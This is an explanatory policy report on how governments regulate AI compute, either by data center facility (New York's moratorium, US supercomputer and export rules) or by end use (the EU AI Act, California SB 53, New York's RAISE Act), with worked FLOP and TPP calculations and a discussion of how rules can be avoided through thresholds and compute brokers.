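# Regulating AI compute by facility or by use, and evasion through compute brokers

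## Who stands between an AI chip and its user

Computing power, or "compute", is the processing capacity needed to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of the compute that matters for AI is in data centers, which are buildings that house servers and the electricity supply and cooling they need. Governments now use compute as a way to control AI. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, and the European Union imposes extra duties on developers who use very large amounts of compute to train a model.

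A rule on compute can apply to a data center, based on its equipment, its size or the purpose its builders intended, or to what people do with the equipment, such as training a model above a set size. The difference is modest for a company that buys, houses and uses its own chips, because the same company is responsible for everything. But different companies often fill those roles. The owner of a building may know nothing about the computing inside it, and the company doing the computing may own no hardware.

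### One chip, from factory to workload

This section follows the H100, a chip that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Newer chips have overtaken it, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says its generation still powers some of America's largest AI data centers. NVIDIA designs the chip, which has 80 billion transistors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates it, according to NVIDIA (2022). NVIDIA knows what the chip can do and who bought it first. The first buyer is often a server builder, which mounts four or eight H100s in a machine with ordinary processors, memory and network connections, and then sells the machine. The builder knows its customer and a delivery address.

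The next party is the owner, who holds legal title to the server. The owner might be a technology company, a university, or a leasing firm that never runs the server itself. It can sell the server, move it or rent it out, but it can't see any of the computing unless it also runs the server.

The data center operator houses the server. In colocation, the operator rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. A colocation operator controls physical access and electricity. It can tell how much power a customer draws and when, but it normally can't log in to the servers.

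A cloud provider has administrative control of its servers and sells access to them over the internet. The form that matters most here is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing power and installs its own software. Some cloud companies, nicknamed neoclouds, do little except rent out AI chips. A cloud provider sees more than a landlord does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what providers already record for billing, service optimization and fraud detection: the types of chip a customer uses, the chip-hours, how the chips connect to one another, the power draw and the network traffic. A provider can learn a lot about the scale of a job from these records, but little about its content. The H100 chip has a feature called confidential computing, which further limits what the provider can see by sealing off a running workload inside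 the hardware. An H100 can also be split into as many as seven isolated parts, so a single chip may have seven different customers using it.

A reseller may stand between the cloud provider and the final customer, buying capacity in bulk and selling it in smaller pieces. The cloud provider's records list the reseller as the customer. The reseller knows the name of its own buyer, who may be another reseller. In this report, a compute broker is any firm that passes computing capacity from its owner to a user, whether by lease, cloud service, resale or marketplace.

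The customer at the far end of the chain chooses the workload (the program and data that the chip processes), and only this customer knows for certain what the work is for. Knowledge of the hardware is concentrated at the other end, and the contracts in between may not pass on either kind of information.

### Four kinds of work on the same hardware

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a developer starts with near-random weights and adjusts them using a very large body of text, images or other data until the model's predictions improve. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call this the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips working together on one job.

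Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to give it a specialty or change how it behaves. It usually takes far less compute than the original training, and a different company can do it.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Sastry and colleagues grouped one form of it with fine-tuning as an "enhancement" that follows the main training. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

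Inference means running a finished model to get answers. A single answer takes much less compute than a training run, but a popular service produces answers around the clock for millions of people.

All four consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results, and the H100 contains units built for that operation. When NVIDIA launched the chip, it advertised training up to nine times faster than on its predecessor and inference up to thirty times faster. NVIDIA also promotes the chip on its product page for genome sequencing, scientific simulation and data analytics. An inspector who walks into a hall of H100s therefore learns that somebody could train a large model there, but not whether anybody is doing so.

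Internet traffic is one outward sign of whether a cluster is training models or serving customers. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. Reinforcement learning makes this contrast less clear because it involves running the model at great scale without outside customers.

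### Counting operations

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is a total, in FLOP. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. (The abbreviation FLOPS can mean either, which causes endless confusion.)

Speed alone is a poor basis for comparing chips, because a chip can do more operations per second if the numbers are shorter and cruder. US export law handles this with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the formula:

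TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 accounts for the one multiplication and one addition in each step. Manufacturers normally count both in their published speeds, so in practice one multiplies the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. The legal definition counts only the "dense" speed, without the shortcut. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* (2026), a hardware page for a university cluster, confirms that the dense speed is half as high. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the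 same. At 64 bits it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 4,300, which is below the 4,800 at which the main US control on advanced chips begins. But the highest value counts, so the H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

Aggregate TPP is the summed TPP of all the chips that a rule counts together. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of roughly 127,000. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million, which 758 H100s would exceed.

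TPP measures a chip's theoretical maximum performance, so an idle H100 has the same TPP as one running at full speed. The amount of computation a chip performs also depends on how long it runs. A thousand H100s at full 16-bit speed perform about 10^18 operations per second and would take about 117 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Ten thousand would take 12 days. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical speed, but a much smaller cluster can still reach the same total as a larger one by running for longer.

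### Why governments regulate compute at all

Chips are physical objects, whereas the other main technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hard to take back, as are finished models. Heim and colleagues base their case for governing compute on this difference. They argue that large-scale training is detectable because it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power in one place. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a government can keep chips from particular buyers, and it is quantifiable. Very few firms can design the best chips, fabricate them or make the machines that fabricators need, so a regulator has only a few companies to deal with.

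This argument works well for chips but less well for users, who may be on a different continent from the hardware. The problem is clearest with excludability. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, concluded in an advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. Quantifiability is limited too. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers and providers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check the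 figures.

Another objection is that compute is the wrong thing to count. Algorithms improve, so a given level of ability needs less compute each year, and some specialized models never needed much. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They reply that as long as more compute keeps producing more ability, the most capable models will come from a few very large users. That seems right for the most capable models, but it does little to address an ability that stays dangerous as the compute it requires falls.

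Other objections would hold even if the controls worked perfectly. Records of who computes what, and when, can expose personal information and trade secrets, and each additional agency or company with access to them is another possible source of leaks. Control over compute is also power over a resource that much of the economy increasingly needs. Heim and colleagues, who favor governing compute, warn that companies may capture the regulator, officials may use the power corruptly, and authoritarian governments may use it to entrench themselves.

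They propose to limit the damage by exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, reviewing thresholds regularly and building in safeguards such as judicial review. To protect privacy, they suggest that identity checks on cloud customers should cover only direct purchasers of large amounts of AI compute, which would spare ordinary consumers almost entirely. But when the direct purchaser is a reseller, such a check would identify only the reseller and not the people who use the chips.

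### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a fact that makes a legal duty apply. A facility-based trigger depends on a data center's purpose, equipment, capacity, location or power. For example, a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required cloud providers to report any cluster that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and a set networking speed. An end-use trigger depends on what the computing power is used for. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce the serious risks the model poses.

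Either kind of trigger has five elements, and the two examples fill them in differently.

| Element | US cluster reporting | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | A computing cluster | A general-purpose AI model |
| Measure | Theoretical speed and networking speed | Total operations used in training |
| Moment of assessment | While the provider has the cluster | When the training total passes the threshold |
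| Who must comply | The provider hosting the cluster | The developer of the model |
| What that party must know | Its own equipment | Its own training runs |

The measure can include intentions as well as numbers. In the 2023 export rule, whether a chip below 4,800 TPP was controlled at all depended partly on whether it was "designed or marketed" for data centers. It also matters when a facility or its use is measured, because a building's equipment changes slowly, while its tenants and their work can change overnight.

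In both examples, the company that must comply has the information it needs, since a provider can count its own chips and a developer can add up its own training. Rules are much harder to apply when a different company holds that information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is such a rule. It requires a chip exporter to get a license if the exporter has "knowledge" that a data center will supply large amounts of computing power, even indirectly, to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the test applies to what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. The chips may have no user at that point, and the exporter may never deal with the eventual user.

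## Rules that attach to a data center

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, which paused some state permits for large data centers. The pause gives state agencies time to study how data centers affect the electricity grid, water and air. The order isn't about AI safety, but it is short, affects real projects, and contains every step of a facility-based rule.

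### From definition to penalty

A rule that attaches to a data center must first define one. According to a client note from the law firm Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), New York's moratorium order covers a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites, that houses computing or telecommunications equipment and consumes, or can consume, at least 50 megawatts (MW). Because of the words "can consume", a half-empty building counts at its full capacity. The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

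Officials then need evidence that a project fits the definition, which they can get most easily from the developer. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) reports that the state's environmental department may require an applicant to state in writing whether its application relates to a data center. A developer therefore can't avoid the order just by leaving the words "data center" out of the plans.

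Other evidence comes from outside the data center. A request for a grid connection states how many megawatts the developer wants, usually long before the building opens. Orders for transformers, chillers and chips leave purchase records. Satellite images show new halls, cooling equipment and substations, although they don't show which chips are inside. If a data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it is due to receive, the chips may be going somewhere else. US export officials include such a data center in their published warning signs, as quoted in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

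The rule must also specify which stage of a project determines whether it applies. New York's order depends on whether the department had declared an application complete before July 14, while a bill the state legislature passed in June depends on whether construction has started. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares the two. A project that has laid its foundations but has an incomplete application must wait under the order, though the bill would let it continue.

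Once the order applies, the department must set the application aside until another agency finishes a statewide environmental study. The governor's office expects the study to take about a year, but Kosek and Lee point out that the pause ends with the agency's findings, not on a fixed date. The penalty for the developer is delay, and it applies only if the project needs a permit that the order covers. Local permitting continues as usual. Davis Polk adds that a project needing only routine registrations from the department can still go ahead.

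### What the building is for

A law can define the data centers it covers by their purpose, by their capacity, or by whether a government has listed them. Purpose is the most direct criterion for a legislator worried about AI, because the law can cover data centers designed or mainly used for AI.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026, takes this approach in part. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The bill covers connected sites under common control that "are used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", but it doesn't define "at scale". Because the wording refers to current use, it fits an upgrade to a working AI data center better than it fits a new building. Officials would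 have to judge a new building by the developer's plans, and a developer with no tenants yet can truthfully call the project a general-purpose data center.

The bill avoids this problem with a second test, which covers a site of more than 20 MW if its design or equipment can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool individual components with liquid. These are physical signs of AI hardware. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so two in one rack would reach the power threshold. An inspector can check the power supply and the pipes without knowing anything about the tenants. But a large scientific computing center could meet the same test without training any AI models.

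The Secretary of Energy could enforce these rules by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and making future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill sets no fine. In March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

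Primary use is harder to determine when a site has mixed uses. Suppose a 60 MW site in New York contains a university laboratory and a hall that the university rents to an AI company. Whether the site's primary use is research could depend on whether use is measured by floor area, electricity, revenue or hours of computing. Davis Polk advised clients with early-stage projects to consider whether one of the exemptions applied. This is ordinary legal advice, and following it is lawful avoidance, but it shows how quickly developers can begin to design projects around an exemption based on purpose.

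The Bureau of Industry and Security had to settle a similar question about chip factories in China. Its October 2022 export rule restricted supplies to any "facility" that makes advanced chips, and companies wanted to know how it applied to factories that also made older ones. The bureau's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* answered that one restricted production line brings the whole building under the control, but that each building on a campus counts separately. This test is clear and easy to apply, but in a data center a single AI tenant would bring every other tenant in the building under the rule, while a developer with several buildings could put its AI work in one and keep the rest outside the rule.

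The "designed or marketed" wording in US chip rules is a purpose test too. One exception lets companies export certain advanced chips without the usual license, but Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains that the same wording excludes the most powerful data center chips. A company using the exception has to submit data sheets or other documents on the chip's design and marketing. So sales material written by the manufacturer helps determine the chip's legal status.

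A description that is accurate when a data center opens can go out of date, because an ordinary cloud data center can switch to AI a few years later if it has enough power and cooling. The federal bill would apply to some of these conversions because it covers upgrades, and New York's order covers expansions. But replacing servers in an existing building may not require a new permit, in which case New York's officials would have no application to put on hold.

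### How much the building can compute

Capacity is easier to prove than purpose. The US supercomputer control of October 2022 is a capacity test, although the regulations file it under "end use". The rule in the Federal Register defines a supercomputer as a computing system that can perform either of the following within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less:

- 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or
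- 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers.

A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. The volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor filled with racks 6.5 feet high, enough for 400 racks of the rule's example size. The space may include the aisles between racks and adjacent floors of the same building. The definition does not depend on what the machine computes, so a machine that runs weather models counts the same as one that simulates nuclear explosions.

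An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so reaching 100 petaflops takes about 1,500 chips, or 187 eight-chip servers. Even with one server per rack, the system would take up less than half of the permitted space.

The same 2022 rule separately required a license to send the most powerful chips to China, whatever the buyer planned to do with them, so the supercomputer control matters most for less powerful chips, computers and components. An exporter needs a license for these if it has "knowledge", at the time of export, that they will go into a supercomputer in China or be used to install, operate or repair one. No license exceptions apply, and the government presumes it will deny the application unless the end user is headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. The current text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node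 integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, extends the control to Macau and to every country in the group that includes China.

Morgan Lewis explains that "knowledge" covers more than actual knowledge. It includes having reason to know something or being aware that it is highly probable. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty for violations of US export controls that rested on this broader meaning. An exporter that ignores obvious warning signs therefore takes a serious risk. But a company that sells processors through a distributor may have no idea that they will end up in a supercomputer. In 2022 the Bureau expected only five extra license applications a year from the section of the regulations that contains this control, compared with 1,600 from its new controls on chips and computers. The low figure isn't good evidence of how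 much trade the control stopped, because few companies apply for a license they expect the government to refuse.

The 2022 definition of a supercomputer has two weaknesses as a test for AI. First, it applies a volume limit, so an engineer could spread the machines out until no block of 41,600 cubic feet holds 100 petaflops, though this would require longer cables and more floor space. Second, it measures speed on 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, which suit scientific simulation. AI mostly uses shorter numbers, and the H100 handles 8-bit numbers about thirty times as fast as 64-bit ones. A manufacturer could remove much of the circuitry for long numbers and still have an excellent AI chip, and a building full of such chips might never count as a supercomputer.

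Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a definition more specific to AI. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. Until the Commerce Department set a different definition, the duty applied to clusters in a single data center with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The networking condition distinguished clusters that could train one large model from halls of unrelated servers.

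The order didn't specify the bit length of the numbers used in the operations it counted. It would take about 50,500 H100s to reach the threshold if 8-bit operations are counted, or about 101,000 if 16-bit operations are. TPP avoids this ambiguity. The owner of a cluster had to report it but didn't need permission to build or run it.

State bills usually count megawatts instead, which suits them because they are mainly about electricity. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) defines a data center as a facility with a peak demand of at least 1 MW for computing, data processing and similar services, and a "large" one as having a peak demand of at least 20 MW. The bill would bar the environmental department from issuing new permits to large data centers for a year. The definition applies to facilities that receive electric, gas or water service from a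 utility, that have asked for it, or that have caused the utility to spend money preparing for it. A developer would struggle to build a data center that met none of these conditions. On December 2 the bill was still on its way to the governor's desk, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026).

| Rule | What makes a site covered | Status |
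|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer control, 2022 | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 petaflops (32-bit) within 41,600 cubic feet | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second in one data center, with fast networking | Revoked January 2025 |
| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more, with exemptions by primary use | In force since July 2026 |
| New York bill | 20 MW or more for the permit ban | Passed by the legislature; not yet signed in early December 2026 |
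| Federal moratorium bill | AI "at scale", or over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Introduced 2026 |

Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just under it. Davis Polk suggested that clients consider whether they could restructure a project to fall below 50 MW. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, a 49 MW site could run 35,000 of them. Their aggregate TPP would be about 554 million, or 46 times the threshold in the US remote-access rule of November 2026. At their full theoretical 16-bit speed, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over three days.

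This mismatch would be a flaw in a rule meant to control AI, but New York's order is about the grid, and a 49 MW site puts the same load on the grid whatever its chips are doing. The mismatch would also grow as newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If a new chip were three times as efficient as the H100, the 49 MW site could do the work of 105,000 H100s without drawing more power. Thresholds in operations per second have the opposite problem. As chips improve, smaller and cheaper installations reach the threshold, so a rule that at first covers a handful of giant clusters can eventually cover ordinary companies unless regulators keep raising it.

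A developer might also divide a large project into smaller ones. The New York bill counts facilities at the same site as one if they have a common owner or if one company controls them, including by contract. The federal bill also counts adjacent and connected sites under common control as one, and it applies whether a site has one occupant or many, so a colocation operator couldn't escape it by claiming that each tenant was a separate data center. But two unrelated companies with adjacent 19 MW buildings would still each be below the federal bill's 20 MW threshold.

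### Sites on an official list

Under a status test, officials decide about a site once and put it on a list, and exporters and inspectors then only have to check the list. Sometimes a site's location is enough to bring it under a rule. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns developers that foreign investment in US real estate may face national security review if the site is close to a listed military installation or within certain ports. This applies even before anyone has chosen the chips.

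The US Validated End-User program, a more elaborate example, lets an approved data center company receive controlled chips without an individual license for each shipment. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the version the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other destinations, most of them close allies, could apply for a "universal" authorization to build in most of the world. Companies from most other countries could apply for a "national" authorization, which covered a single country. Both authorizations excluded China and other countries in its group.

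A universal authorization worked roughly as follows:

1. The company applied and committed itself to security requirements.
2. The government published its name, together with the address of every authorized data center.
3. The company gave 180 days' notice before any chips went to a new data center.
4. It kept within limits on where it placed its computing power. No more than 25% could be outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

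The program gave companies a reason to cooperate, because those that wanted validated status had to disclose their sites to get it. A developer facing a moratorium instead has an incentive to play down its building so that it falls outside the definition. The program also covered cases where one company owned the chips and another operated them, by requiring the operator to get its own authorization. But a list of addresses doesn't identify customers who rent servers over the internet.

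An approved data center can stay on the list while its tenants, its chips and even its owner change, so officials have to require notice of changes, inspect sites again, or let approvals expire. The value of approval depends on politics. The January 2025 version of the list was part of a wider set of controls known as the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morgan Lewis noted in February 2026 that the rule was still in the regulations. A company planning a data center to last twenty years couldn't know whether approval would be essential, optional or meaningless by the time the site opened.

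Registration could also be compulsory and international. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government has declared to an international body, which would monitor the chips.

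Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000. A threshold this low leaves little to gain from keeping a cluster just below it. But at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars, so satellites and electricity companies couldn't identify it. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onward and find those already in private hands, which is much harder than registering large buildings.

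### Why regulate the building anyway

Despite these problems, rules about buildings have a strong practical advantage because the biggest sites are few and hard to hide. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centers waiting to connect to the state's grid, with a total demand of 9,682 MW. They average about 346 MW each, almost seven times the 50 MW threshold in the governor's order. A developer planning a 346 MW site could get under that threshold only by giving up most of the project or dividing it among several sites.

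Officials can also identify who is responsible for a data center, because a developer signs the permit application, an electricity customer signs the contract with the utility, and the building stays where it is. Officials have the most leverage if a rule applies before construction, when the developer still needs their approval and can still change the plans. If the rule applied only to finished buildings, officials would have to order a company to stop using equipment it had already spent a great deal of money on.

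These advantages are greatest when the building itself causes the harm, such as by straining the grid or using too much water. They are weaker when the danger comes from a particular model or customer, because the building is then only an indirect sign of the danger.

The visibility of data centers also has political consequences, because when a rule covers only a few sites, both officials and people seeking exceptions can name each one. In April 2026 Maine nearly adopted the first statewide moratorium, which would have banned data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills supported the idea of a moratorium but vetoed the bill because it had no exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay (Office of Governor Janet Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The state House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds needed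 (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

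## Rules that attach to training or inference

A rule with an end-use trigger applies to what somebody does with computing power, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts the same duties on a company that trains a large model in its own data center as on one that rents every chip. The owner of the building usually has no duties under the rule and may never learn that it covered a tenant's work.

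### From training run to notification

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

A developer first has to decide whether its model is general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow job is outside the rules even if its training exceeded that threshold. The Commission's examples include models that forecast the weather, play chess or transcribe speech, each trained with 10^24 FLOP.

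The developer then estimates the total before the main training run begins, which is feasible because a large run requires months of planning and a reserved block of chips. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method used to calculate it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep counting during training and any further development of the model. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

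A developer may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the 10^25 threshold on its own initiative if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

These duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Hiring a contractor to train the model doesn't shift the duties, and neither does renting chips abroad, because the law also covers providers outside the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover even a model that a company never releases to the public.

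### Estimating the size of a run

The usual estimate for training a language model is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

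Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

| Law | Threshold | The example model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Covered, at 9.6 times the threshold | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Not covered, by 4% | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Not covered, by 4% | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

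The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. So an outsider can't tell from a model's advertised size alone which laws apply.

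The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware use, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their theoretical speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Twenty thousand H100s running at half their theoretical 16-bit speed would reach 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 112 days. A cloud provider has the first three figures in its records or can look them up, but it would have to guess the share of theoretical speed achieved and know that all the chips were working on one model.

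Unlike TPP, the Commission's count gives every operation the same weight regardless of bit length. A developer can finish sooner by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, but this doesn't lower the total.

### Three laws in December 2026

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

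The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the threshold was still unchanged in September.

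California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broad, adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

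New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same scope as California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026. The original bill covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train; the final version instead follows California's definition (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The heavier duties now depend on the developer's revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

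The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A company that trains models in Texas and sells them in Manhattan will therefore come under the act, but not under the governor's order on data centers. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### What the developer has to add up

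The estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 operations covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. California's total also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The example model is 4 × 10^24 operations short of 10^26, and reinforcement learning could easily make up the difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so each token used in reinforcement learning takes 3.2 × 10^12 operations. The model would pass 10^26 after about 1.25 trillion tokens, or 125 million attempts at tasks of 10,000 tokens each.

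The EU's general rule is to count all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

- **Counted:** pretraining, fine-tuning and other computing that directly changes the parameters; private synthetic data (training text that another model wrote), including text the developer threw away; and the training behind any existing weights that the developer merged into the model.
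- **Not counted:** synthetic data that is open to the public; safety tests; failed experiments; training a separate model to score answers; and training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer then transfers to a smaller one, a process called distillation.

Under these rules, two identical models can have different legal status. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 20 trillion tokens of text, and its developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and training the small model takes 3.6 × 10^24, for a total of almost 2 × 10^25, about twice the EU's threshold. If the text were publicly available, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the small model would fall well below the threshold. The 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the small one in either case. The Commission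 exempts public synthetic text for a practical reason, which is that nobody can reliably tell it from other public text.

A developer often can't know the final compute total when training starts. It may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving, discard far more synthetic data than it planned, or retrain the model after release. The Commission counts all later work by the same developer toward the same model, so a model can cross the threshold months after it goes on sale. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. For the example model, that allows anything from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but California's threshold falls within it, and California's definition mentions no margin.

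SB 53 covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, so the duty can apply before the developer reaches the threshold. But this makes coverage depend on the developer's plans. A developer that honestly plans to stop at 9.6 × 10^25 isn't covered until it changes its mind, and only people inside the company would know when that happened. The law is also unclear about a company that retrains somebody else's model. One definition adds the original run to the later changes, while another refers to the computing power that "the person" used. If the original run counts, the company needs to know how much computing power that run used, and it may have no way to find out.

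### Why inference has no natural threshold

Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, plus some extra for long inputs. The example model needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer, which a single H100 could in theory perform in under a second. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 12.5 billion such answers. A service with 100 million daily users who each ask ten questions would reach that total in less than two weeks, and nearly all of those answers would be harmless.

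A limit on total inference would mainly catch popular services. A limit on each job wouldn't work any better, because the harm depends on the task. Instructions for breaking into a hospital's network take no more computing than a recipe of the same length. A training run at least produces one lasting model that a regulator can name and test, while inference consists of billions of short jobs that a customer can spread over many accounts and machines.

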